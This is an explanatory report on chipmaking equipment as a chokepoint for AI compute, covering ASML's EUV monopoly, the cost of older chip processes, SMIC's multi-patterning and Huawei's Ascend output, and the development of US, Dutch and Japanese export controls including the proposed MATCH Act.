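# Chipmaking equipment chokepoints in AI governance: ASML's monopoly, export controls and their limits

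## Why chipmaking tools are a chokepoint for AI

Chipmaking tools, also called semiconductor manufacturing equipment, are machines that turn discs of silicon into computer chips. A few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make nearly all the advanced ones. One of them, the Dutch company ASML, is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The United States and several allies restrict exports of such tools to China, largely because advanced AI runs on chips that nobody can mass-produce without them.

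### From tools to compute

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, comes from AI chips such as Nvidia's GPUs, which are built for parallel arithmetic. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but leave the manufacturing to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, produce nearly all of the world's supply of AI chips. TSMC then joins each processor to fast memory, most of it from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and data centers link the finished chips by the thousand. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Chips and the computing time to run them accounted for 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI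 had a breakdown.

TSMC and the memory makers buy many kinds of tools from other companies. A chip may have dozens of layers, and the fab repeats much the same cycle for each. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) describes one cycle. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, and a second machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the resist dissolves where the light has struck it. An etching tool then carves the pattern into the film underneath, though for some layers an ion implanter embeds atoms in the material instead. Cleaning tools remove the leftover resist and debris, and a polishing tool flattens the surface for the next layer. Inspection tools check for errors throughout.

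The table lists the countries that led in each kind of tool in 2019 and China's market share. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the grade below EUV.

| Step | Leading countries, 2019 | Chinese firms' share, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | United States, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea | 1.8% |
| Coating and developing resist | Japan | 0.7% |
| Lithography | Netherlands, Japan | None in EUV or immersion DUV |
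| Etching | United States, Japan | Under 1% for conductors, 2.9% for insulators |
| Flattening | United States, Japan | 1.1% |
| Defect inspection | United States, Japan | 1.3% |

These are historical figures, and Chinese toolmakers have gained ground since.

### Why older chips are poor substitutes

A country without the best tools could try to use a larger number of older chips instead. *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains why this is expensive. Part of the reason is chip design. A general-purpose processor does calculations mostly in sequence, whereas an AI chip does many identical ones at once and uses less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors to handle. Khan and Mann estimate that this makes AI chips tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient. A thousandfold gain equals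 26 years of improvement in ordinary processors at the historical pace.

The rest of their case concerns manufacturing, which depends on the tools. The industry calls each generation of chip process a "node", such as 7 nm, though the number is no longer a measured dimension. Each new node has smaller transistors that run faster and use less energy. A companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), estimates that chips made with state-of-the-art processes are at least ten times more cost-effective than comparable older ones over a three-year working life. Specialized design multiplies that advantage by a further 10 to 1,000.

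Khan and Mann built a cost model to support the manufacturing half. It estimates what TSMC would have charged in 2020 to make an imaginary processor with 90.7 billion transistors at each node. The technology site TechSpot reproduced the estimates for the newer nodes in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. The last row below is one price divided by the other.

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
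|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass production began | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| Chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |

A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16/12 nm wafer, but it holds about six times as many of these processors, so each one costs less. The Chinese technology site 雷锋网 reported in *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan* (2020) that the 5 nm chip costs $426 in total, including $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing.

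A buyer who stays at 16/12 nm pays about 40 percent more per chip, so the manufacturing price alone falls far short of a tenfold penalty. Most of the penalty comes from electricity, and it grows with the age of the process. At older nodes, energy can cost more than production, according to a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu that Buteau summarizes in *Compute Is Not a Commodity*. Lu also cites an estimate that leading-node chips are about 33 times more cost-effective than trailing-node chips once operating costs are included. Buteau warns that this ratio is not constant, since it depends on the electricity price, the reference design and how heavily the owner uses the chip.

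Jones (2020), whose company sells competing cost models, disputed the inputs to Khan and Mann's model in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*. He objected that they applied the same cost ratios to every node and used a depreciation rate of about 25 percent a year, which does not match TSMC's accounts. He concluded that their wafer prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. If he is right, old chips are even worse value than Khan and Mann thought, which strengthens their argument.

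A more serious limit is that the model gives little evidence against chips that are only slightly old. The 7 nm and 5 nm versions cost almost the same to make, though the 5 nm process uses about 30 percent less power at equal speed. The extra power is a real handicap for a large data center running 7 nm chips, but a government could subsidize it. Khan's brief also counted everything from 16 nm down as state of the art. The tenfold figure therefore supports the claim that a country stuck several nodes behind cannot compete on cost, but gives little support for extending that claim to a country one node behind.

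Better tools are not the only source of progress in AI chips. Nvidia's 2022 H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as its 2016 P100. Epoch AI attributes recent advances to denser transistors, better chip architecture and lower-precision arithmetic. Designers who have to use an older process can still improve the architecture and lower the precision, but by 2025 the industry had already taken most of the easy gains from lower precision.

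### What counts as a chokepoint

Khan and colleagues call an item a chokepoint if advanced chip production requires it and only the United States and its allies produce it. To apply this test, they rated China's capability in every segment of the supply chain, from high to minimal or none, and counted the segments where it was low or worse.

Having few suppliers does not by itself make a tool a chokepoint. In 2019 only American firms made the lasers that mark wafers with identifiers, but the world market was about $500,000 and Khan and colleagues thought China could readily develop its own. A tool can also stop being a chokepoint as Chinese firms catch up. The Chinese firm AMEC was selling etching tools good enough for TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm lines, and the United States had removed dry etching tools from its export control list in 2016 because it recognized that China was competitive in them.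 Only the most advanced etching tools, which remove material one atomic layer at a time, were still a chokepoint.

Firms headquartered in the United States held 44 percent of the 2019 market for fab tools, compared with 29 percent for Japanese firms, 23 percent for European firms and 1 percent for Chinese firms. Chinese firms had a larger share of fabrication itself, at 7 percent. Fab tools accounted for only about 15 percent of the value added across the supply chain, so their strategic importance comes from how hard they are to replace rather than from the money involved.

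The American 44 percent includes almost nothing in lithography, the category that Khan and colleagues ranked first for several reasons. Scanners, the machines that project a mask's pattern onto wafer after wafer, are the only tools that combine fine detail with high output. Electron-beam tools can draw lines as fine, but so slowly that manufacturers use them mainly to make the masks. Advanced scanners do the work that demands the most precision. They are also the most expensive tools in a fab, and their cost and complexity have left the market with very few sellers. An EUV scanner also lets a fab skip some steps it would otherwise perform on other tools.

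A fab without EUV can partly compensate by adding deposition and etching steps, which makes American and Japanese tools more important to a country that cannot buy from ASML. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) therefore treated deposition, etching and process control tools as secondary chokepoints. The United States can restrict many of these tools by itself, but it needs the Netherlands and Japan to restrict lithography.

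### Why ASML's monopoly has lasted

Nikon of Japan competes with ASML in immersion DUV, but nobody competes with it in EUV, partly because EUV scanners are so hard to build. Each contains about 100,000 parts and two kilometers of hose, and the hardest components come from companies that spent many years learning to make them. Zeiss, in Germany, supplies the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, supplies the laser that drives the light source. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the source itself. A competitor would have to reproduce the work of these companies as well as ASML's own.

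Khan concluded, from CSET's analysis and conversations with experts, that China's main bottleneck was know-how that engineers acquire only by doing the work, more than blueprints, funding or machines to take apart. ASML has decades of such experience from scanners running in its customers' fabs, which reveal faults that prototypes would not. The record of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading lithography company, fits this account. By 2021 it had reportedly developed a 90 nm machine, many generations behind EUV, but Khan and colleagues found that even Chinese fabs were not using it for mass production. SMEE's machines were mostly used for packaging, which is less demanding.

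ASML's customers also had reason to keep it ahead. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which together controlled nearly all of the world's most advanced logic chip capacity, invested in ASML to support its EUV research. Any later entrant would therefore have to win over buyers who had already helped fund ASML's machine. Khan judged in December 2019 that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years, a period that ends in December 2029.

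### Denying compute and governing it

Rivalry with China is one argument for controlling chips. Another, made in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), is that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to regulate. Data, algorithms and trained models can be copied easily, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply. Officials can also count chips, large clusters draw enough power to be noticeable, and a handful of companies dominate the steps of chip production.

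Sastry and colleagues see three ways to use compute to govern AI. The first is visibility, which governments could gain by keeping an international registry of AI chips or requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. The second is allocation, or influencing who gets compute and for what, to favor beneficial projects, spread capacity among countries or change the overall pace of AI. The third is enforcement, for example by physically limiting how many other chips a chip can connect to or requiring several parties to consent to a risky training run.

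Chipmaking tools support these mechanisms indirectly. A chip registry is practical if the chips come from a few known fabs, and a built-in limit works only if manufacturers agree to include it. As long as new fabs need machines from a few allied countries, it is hard for a large producer to emerge outside such a scheme. Most of these mechanisms remain proposals, however, and the authors disagree about which would be desirable. They warn that the mechanisms could threaten privacy and concentrate too much power, that better algorithms may reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, and that controls give their targets a motive to build a separate supply chain.

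People often confuse this program with efforts to keep compute away from a rival state. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) objects to chip exports, arguing that they expand the compute the Chinese Communist Party can use against American interests. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes the Trump administration's export control strategy as an effort to deny powerful AI compute to strategic rivals. Such efforts limit only the rival's compute, whereas the proposals of Sastry and colleagues would also apply to a laboratory in California.

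CSET's original plan, in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), was for the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chipmaking tools so that it would have to keep importing advanced chips. They would sell it those chips freely for peaceful commercial purposes but withhold them from uses such as military AI and surveillance. This leverage depends on continued sales, because the allies can't threaten to cut off chips that China isn't importing. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted advanced AI chips, with several changes to the rules, and so has moved toward denying China the chips as well as the tools.

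Whether the allies restrict chipmaking tools or chips affects how well AI chips can be governed later. Huawei makes its Ascend AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain that it developed after American controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Ascend chips made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. A registry or built-in limit arranged with TSMC would not cover them. As long as controls on tools keep that separate chain small, they both limit China's access to AI chips and preserve the ability to govern chips later. Controls on chips also limit China's access, but they give it a stronger reason to expand the separate chain.

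## How lithography limits which AI chips can be made

Huawei's separate manufacturing chain depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its most advanced chips with immersion DUV. The optics of the two machines make this possible but expensive.

### How EUV and immersion DUV machines work

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. According to ASML, a generator shoots tiny droplets at 70 meters per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a stronger pulse vaporizes the pancake into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, along with other radiation. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second. A curved mirror then collects the light. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an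 EUV scanner* compares this mirror to the inside of a headlight.

Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, each mirror in the optical system has more than 100 layers and is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. The mirrors still absorb some light, and only a fraction reaches the wafer. A brighter source lets the machine print faster, so ASML plans to double the number of droplets to 100,000 a second and hit each with three pulses, as heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports.

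An immersion DUV machine is simpler than an EUV machine. Its argon fluoride laser produces 193 nm light, which passes through glass, so ordinary lenses can focus it. A layer of purified water between the last lens and the wafer lets the machine print finer patterns than it could through air.

### The resolution limit

The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML uses to compare its machines:

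smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines, and half that distance, the half-pitch, is roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics can collect and focus. It equals the refractive index of the material above the wafer multiplied by the sine of the steepest angle at which the light arrives. Air has a refractive index of about 1, so the numerical aperture of a dry machine can't exceed 1, whereas water allows 1.35. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the photoresist and mask design. Engineers can lower it, but the physical limit for a single exposure is 0.25.

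| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | k1 | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.27 | 39 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 nm |
| Newest EUV ("High NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.32 | 8 nm |

The k1 values here are typical of demanding production work. ASML's product page for the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* immersion machine lists a resolution of 38 nm, almost exactly what the formula gives. Better immersion optics could improve this only slightly, since even at the physical minimum for k1 the half-pitch would be about 36 nm.

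### How multi-patterning closes the gap

A fab can get below this limit by building one layer in several stages. The most direct method is to split a dense pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches half the lines, then prints the other half in the gaps.

Another method uses the thickness of a film to set the spacing. The fab prints widely spaced lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, leaving twice as many lines of film at half the pitch. Doing this twice gives four times as many lines. Further exposures cut the lines into the shapes the circuit needs.

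Immersion DUV can print a pitch of about 77 nm in one exposure, so double patterning brings it to about 39 nm and quadruple patterning to about 19 nm. A single EUV exposure reaches about 26 nm.

SMIC's current process, N+3, depends heavily on double and quadruple patterning. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei Kirin 9030 phone processor, measured its layers, and inferred the patterning methods from the spacing and shape of the lines.

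| Layer in SMIC's N+3 process | Pitch | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | About 32 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Second wiring layer | 38 nm | Double patterning |
| Third wiring layer | 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Fifth to seventh wiring layers | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |

By the formula, one EUV exposure could print the lines in any of these layers. With immersion DUV, the fins start as lines 128 nm apart, and two rounds of sidewall patterning reduce that spacing to a quarter, or 32 nm. Quadruple patterning therefore doesn't always require four exposures, which affects estimates of how many wafers a scanner can process.

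N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV. The comparable wiring layers in N6 needed only double patterning. STEEL Team and colleagues conclude that SMIC matched N6 on density, but with greater complexity, lower efficiency and worse process control. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3, which is reputed to be a "5 nm" process, as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class process, well short of the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung.

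### What multi-patterning costs

Each extra exposure takes scanner time, and each extra stage adds etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. Alignment also becomes harder. ASML rates the NXT:1980Fi at 2.5 nm of overlay, the error in lining up patterns printed by different machines. That is about 7 percent of a 38 nm half-pitch, but 15 percent of the 16 nm half-pitch in N+3's lowest wiring layer. ASML has better immersion machines, such as the NXT:2050i, for which Raaijmakers (2021) reported an error of 1 nm, down from 3 nm in a 2010 model.

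More steps also mean more chances to ruin a chip. Suppose, using invented numbers, a fab exposes each of 12 layers four times instead of once, which adds 36 exposures. If each extra exposure succeeds 99 percent of the time, the fab keeps 0.99^36, or about 70 percent, of its original yield.

Defects lower yields more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. At a given defect density, yield falls exponentially with the area of the die, the single piece of silicon that holds the circuit. In Epoch AI's example, if a 137 mm² phone die has a yield of 70 percent, an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would have a yield of 12 percent. The same calculation gives yields of about 18 percent for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, and about 35 percent for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies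 smaller to improve yield.

Outsiders' estimates of SMIC's yields are low but vary widely. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Fedasiuk and Torres cite costs 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's for the 5 nm-class process and yields as low as 20 percent, figures that come from a March 2025 news report. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, Lapedus quotes a consultant who estimated yields for three Huawei chips at 25 to 46 percent at 7 nm and 15 to 36 percent at 5 nm, without spelling out the assumptions. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen told Lapedus that the more advanced process was still on a pilot line with yields below 20 percent.

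The cost figure may be a price. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, which relays a Financial Times report, says SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm products and its 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If the prices are per wafer, as is usual for contract chipmakers, a customer would pay more than four times as much for each working chip. SMIC's own costs could be higher still if subsidies cover part of them.

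TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) judged that N+3's yields would be too low for data center chips, which are much larger than phone processors. However, Epoch AI reports that Huawei uses N+3 for the Ascend 950 and that one version of the chip was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights may still be right that yields are poor, but Huawei evidently considers them good enough for smaller dies.

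### How many chips the installed machines could make

AEI argues that China already has enough immersion machines to make AI chips in large numbers. The table shows its estimate recalculated using only machines that ASML shipped in 2024.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines shipped worldwide | 129 | ASML's annual report, cited by AEI |
| Machines bought by Chinese firms | About 90 | 70% share, which AEI takes from CNAS |
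| Wafer passes per machine per year | 2.4 million | 275 wafers an hour, every hour of the year |
| Total passes per year | 217 million | 90 machines at that rate |
| Passes per wafer | 116 | 80 steps, 12 of them exposed four times |
| Most wafers per year | About 1.9 million | 217 million divided by 116 |

China's share of the immersion machines is uncertain. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales in 2024, or about €8.9 billion. AEI values the 90 immersion machines at $5–7 billion, which would fit within that total, so a 70 percent share is plausible. If Chinese firms bought only 41 percent of the immersion machines, they got about 53, and the ceiling falls to 1.1 million wafers.

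The assumed speed is too high for a working fab. In a 2015 announcement carried by EEJournal, ASML gave the NXT:1980Di's speed as 275 wafers an hour, and the newer NXT:1980Fi can process 330. ASML also advertises uptime above 97 percent in *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*. But scanners don't print the whole time they are available, because fabs change masks, run tests and wait for wafers. At half the assumed speed, 90 machines could process about 930,000 wafers a year.

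The figure of 116 passes is also an assumption. AEI says that a 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps and that the dozen or so most critical ones need doubling or quadrupling. Counting four exposures for each of 12 critical steps probably overstates the load, since sidewall methods can need fewer exposures, and cheaper dry DUV machines can print the coarse layers. But AEI also thinks multi-patterning could double the scanner time per wafer, which would mean 160 passes and a ceiling of 1.4 million wafers. AEI's conclusion that the machines could sustain "several million" wafers is hard to derive from its inputs, because even 80 passes per wafer, with no multi-patterning, would give only 2.7 million.

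Huawei needs far fewer wafers than any of these ceilings would allow. AEI cites a target of 1.6 million dies for 2026. If a wafer holds 60 dies and 20 percent of them work, Huawei gets 12 good dies per wafer and needs about 133,000 wafers. Sixty dies per wafer is pessimistic, because it assumes dies of about 850 mm², close to the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure. A standard geometric estimate gives about 80 dies per wafer for the Ascend 910C and 143 for the Ascend 950.

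The target now looks too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Each chip contains two dies, so Huawei needs 3 million good dies. That takes 250,000 wafers at 12 good dies per wafer, but about 130,000 with the actual die sizes and the same 20 percent yield. Six or seven immersion machines running nonstop at the assumed speed could process 130,000 wafers.

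The conclusion also holds if all the unfavorable assumptions are true at once. With 53 machines at half speed and 160 passes per wafer, the maximum output is about 400,000 wafers, still above 250,000. This counts only one year's purchases, and AEI estimates that China has several hundred DUV machines in total.

However, some of the scanner capacity that looks spare on paper may not be available for AI chips. The same machines make ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances, and many belong to companies other than SMIC. The machines also differ in quality. AEI thinks most of the Chinese purchases are of the NXT:1980Fi, which ASML sells for "mid-critical" layers. The finest layers may need machines with better alignment.

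### What limits Huawei first

A fab also needs every other kind of tool, so SMIC's real capacity is well below what its scanners alone would allow. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, of which Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. Nikkei Asia, quoted in Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm-class logic chips*, reported in February 2026 that China was making fewer than 20,000 relatively advanced wafers and hoped to reach 100,000 in one to two years. If Nikkei's figure for current output is monthly and correct, Huawei's AI chips would take more than half of China's advanced output, and fab capacity would be a serious limit even with spare scanners.

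Memory is probably a tighter constraint. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will support only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative and expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Packaging causes further losses, because a failure while joining two processor dies to their memory can waste all of them.

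More immersion machines would not directly relieve these shortages, so banning new sales would have little immediate effect on Huawei's output, but it would matter more for expansion. Making 100,000 wafers a month, at 116 passes per wafer, would occupy about 58 machines at the assumed speed, or 116 at half that speed. China may already own that many, but using them for advanced chips would leave fewer for ordinary ones. China's stock has also kept growing. ASML reported that its immersion sales rose again in 2025 and that its DUV business in China was stronger than it had expected. China provided 33 percent of the company's revenue that year, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026).

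The lack of EUV has a more immediate effect on chip performance. The best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's 2022 H100. Because of this and lower production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 and chip performance to become the larger problem. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a TSMC process with about twice the transistor density of SMIC's N+3, and SMIC's next process should improve on N+3 by only about 20 percent.

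Huawei nonetheless plans to double performance with each of its next two generations. It has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Since the process will barely change, most of the gains have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make manufacturing failures more costly. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, which raises density without finer lithography. It is trying this first in phone chips, whose small dies have fewer defects and give off less heat, and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030.

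## How export controls use the chokepoint

Chinese fabs bought most of their immersion DUV machines legally. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking tools in stages, and each stage left some machines, buyers or kinds of help outside the rules.

### The legal instruments

The basic export control is the license requirement. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, a company needs a license before it ships certain goods to certain buyers. Whether officials grant one depends on the licensing policy. They refuse every application under a policy of denial, while a presumption of denial means they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to make an exception.

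American law applies most easily to American goods. An ASML scanner is Dutch, but its light source may come from Cymer's factory in San Diego. On its own, the light source remains an American product wherever it goes, so ASML has to follow US rules when it sends a replacement from the Netherlands to Shanghai. Once ASML builds it into a scanner, the United States needs another legal basis for controlling the whole machine.

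One basis for applying US rules to foreign-made equipment is its American content. For most goods going to China, the rules apply if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of the value. Suppose, using invented prices, that a $60 million scanner contains a $6 million light source and no other controlled American parts. The American share is 10 percent, so the scanner falls outside the rules. For some goods, Commerce has lowered the threshold to zero, in which case the same light source would make the whole scanner subject to the rules.

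The other basis, the foreign direct product rule, covers foreign goods made directly with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment was made with it. Since December 2024, some versions of the rule have also covered tools that contain a chip made that way. Nearly all chips qualify, and a scanner contains many of them, so the rule could cover an ASML machine even if ASML switched to a Japanese light source. But the rule applies only to the products, buyers and countries that Commerce specifies, and Commerce has exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its main provisions on chipmaking tools.

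Where it has jurisdiction, the Commerce Department can restrict a scanner by its performance, its buyer or its use. The Commerce Control List describes tools in technical terms, under numbers such as 3B001, and a scanner that fits the description needs a license for China whoever buys it. The Entity List restricts sales to named firms, including SMIC since December 2020. End-use controls require a license for tools not otherwise restricted if the seller knows they will go to a fab making advanced chips. Buyers can evade the Entity List and end-use controls by using a front company or misstating their plans. Countrywide controls leave less room for this because they apply to every buyer and use in the country.

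The Commerce Department can also restrict what people do. Since October 2022, "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and American companies, have needed a license to support advanced Chinese fabs, even if the tools are entirely foreign. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later the department exempted individuals who work for companies based in closely allied countries, so this rule now gives the United States little control over ASML's engineers.

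The Netherlands needs none of these arguments. Dutch export law covers a machine that leaves Dutch territory, whatever parts it contains.

### How the controls developed

| Date | Measure | What it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands let ASML's license to ship EUV to China lapse | EUV | All DUV machines |
| October 2022 | US rules on advanced chipmaking | American tools and US persons' help for fabs making advanced logic or memory | Most Dutch and Japanese tools; fabs making older chips |
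| January 2023 | US-Dutch-Japanese understanding, with no published text | Nothing directly | Each ally still had to write its own rules |
| July 2023 | Japanese rule | 23 kinds of tool, including some for lithography, deposition and etching | Sales that Japan chose to license |
| September 2023 | Dutch rule | ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines; some deposition tools | The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
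| October 2023 | US revision, with a zero content threshold for some scanners | The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i if bound for advanced fabs | The same machines if bound for other fabs |
| September 2024 | Dutch extension | Dutch licenses for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Sales that the Netherlands chose to license |
| December 2024 | US revision | More tools, high-bandwidth memory and 140 more listed firms | Tools from the Netherlands, Japan and other exempt countries |

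The Dutch export rule for the NXT:2000i and newer machines took effect on September 1, 2023, but ASML could keep shipping some of them that year under licenses it already held. Around the end of the year, the Dutch government partly revoked a license for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i came under American export controls first, and the Netherlands took over their licensing on September 7, 2024.

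These rules separate the models by overlay, the error in aligning one printed pattern with another. The first Dutch rule covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, and the American revision added those between 1.50 and 2.4 nm. These figures are for a machine aligning a pattern with one it printed itself, which is easier than matching another machine's work. The NXT:1980i achieves about 1.6 nm by this measure, so it fell just outside the first rule.

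A listed firm can also evade controls on named firms by buying through a subsidiary. On September 29, 2025, Commerce extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. It suspended this affiliates rule for one year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, so the rule has applied again since November 10, 2026, unless Commerce extended the suspension. While the rule is suspended, the restrictions apply to a subsidiary only if the subsidiary itself is on the list.

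### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress would replace much of this patchwork with countrywide controls and press the allies to adopt them too. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the first version, H.R. 8170, on April 2 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version, S. 4281, on April 13 (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). Baumgartner then rewrote his bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

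All three versions cover a tool or component if it meets two conditions. First, US law must already apply to it or be capable of applying to it, and any American content is enough. Second, officials must find that no "country of concern", a group that includes China, makes a comparable product in large enough numbers. Under the Senate bill, Chinese output is large enough only if it can meet 75 percent of demand from the countries of concern. A Chinese tool is comparable only if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would consider it at least as good as the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. The House versions use the term "high volume" without defining it.

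This test is broader than Khan and colleagues' definition of a chokepoint because it can cover tools that aren't necessary for advanced chips. Officials could apply it to ASML's dry DUV scanners, which mostly print coarser layers, as long as China has no equivalent. As introduced, both bills also apply the test as of the date of enactment. Read literally, that would keep a tool under control even after Chinese firms could make an equivalent, although officials would review the list every year. The House substitute drops the reference to the enactment date.

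The bills would cover some tools regardless of what officials find. The Senate bill's minimum list includes all immersion DUV machines, along with equipment for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and the vertical connections used in stacked chips. Baumgartner's original bill adds that the immersion machines' overlay and other performance characteristics don't matter, which would end the practice of distinguishing ASML models by fractions of a nanometer. His substitute relies on Commerce's control numbers and sets aside one technical condition for lithography machines, apparently to cover immersion scanners regardless of overlay.

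The countrywide controls exempt existing fabs in China owned by companies based elsewhere. Separate, stricter controls apply to fabs making advanced chips and to facilities owned by certain Chinese firms, which could not buy any item within reach of US law. These firms include SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese toolmakers, though the substitute covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only if they were already under US restrictions on January 1, 2026.

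| Provision | Senate bill | House bill as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single waiver | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest possible delay | 240 days | 240 days | 300 days |
| Policy on tool sales | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at the restricted facilities | License, with a policy of denial | License, with a policy of denial | License, with no policy stated in the main provision |
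| Huawei and Hua Hong named as restricted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

To get the waiver, officials would have to certify that an ally was taking concrete steps toward equivalent controls. If the ally had not adopted them by the deadline, the United States would impose its own controls on that country's tools. It could control an ASML scanner directly or restrict the use of essential components, for example by forbidding ASML to put a Cymer light source in a scanner bound for China. The substitute expressly allows officials to remove existing exemptions for allies and requires them to write to the heads of allied toolmakers to explain the penalties.

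Every version defines "servicing" to include, besides repair, installation, calibration, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on adjusting the manufacturing process, whether in person or remote. The House substitute is ambiguous about how officials should treat applications for this work. Its main provision requires only a license, but a later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard" as sales, which would mean a presumption of denial.

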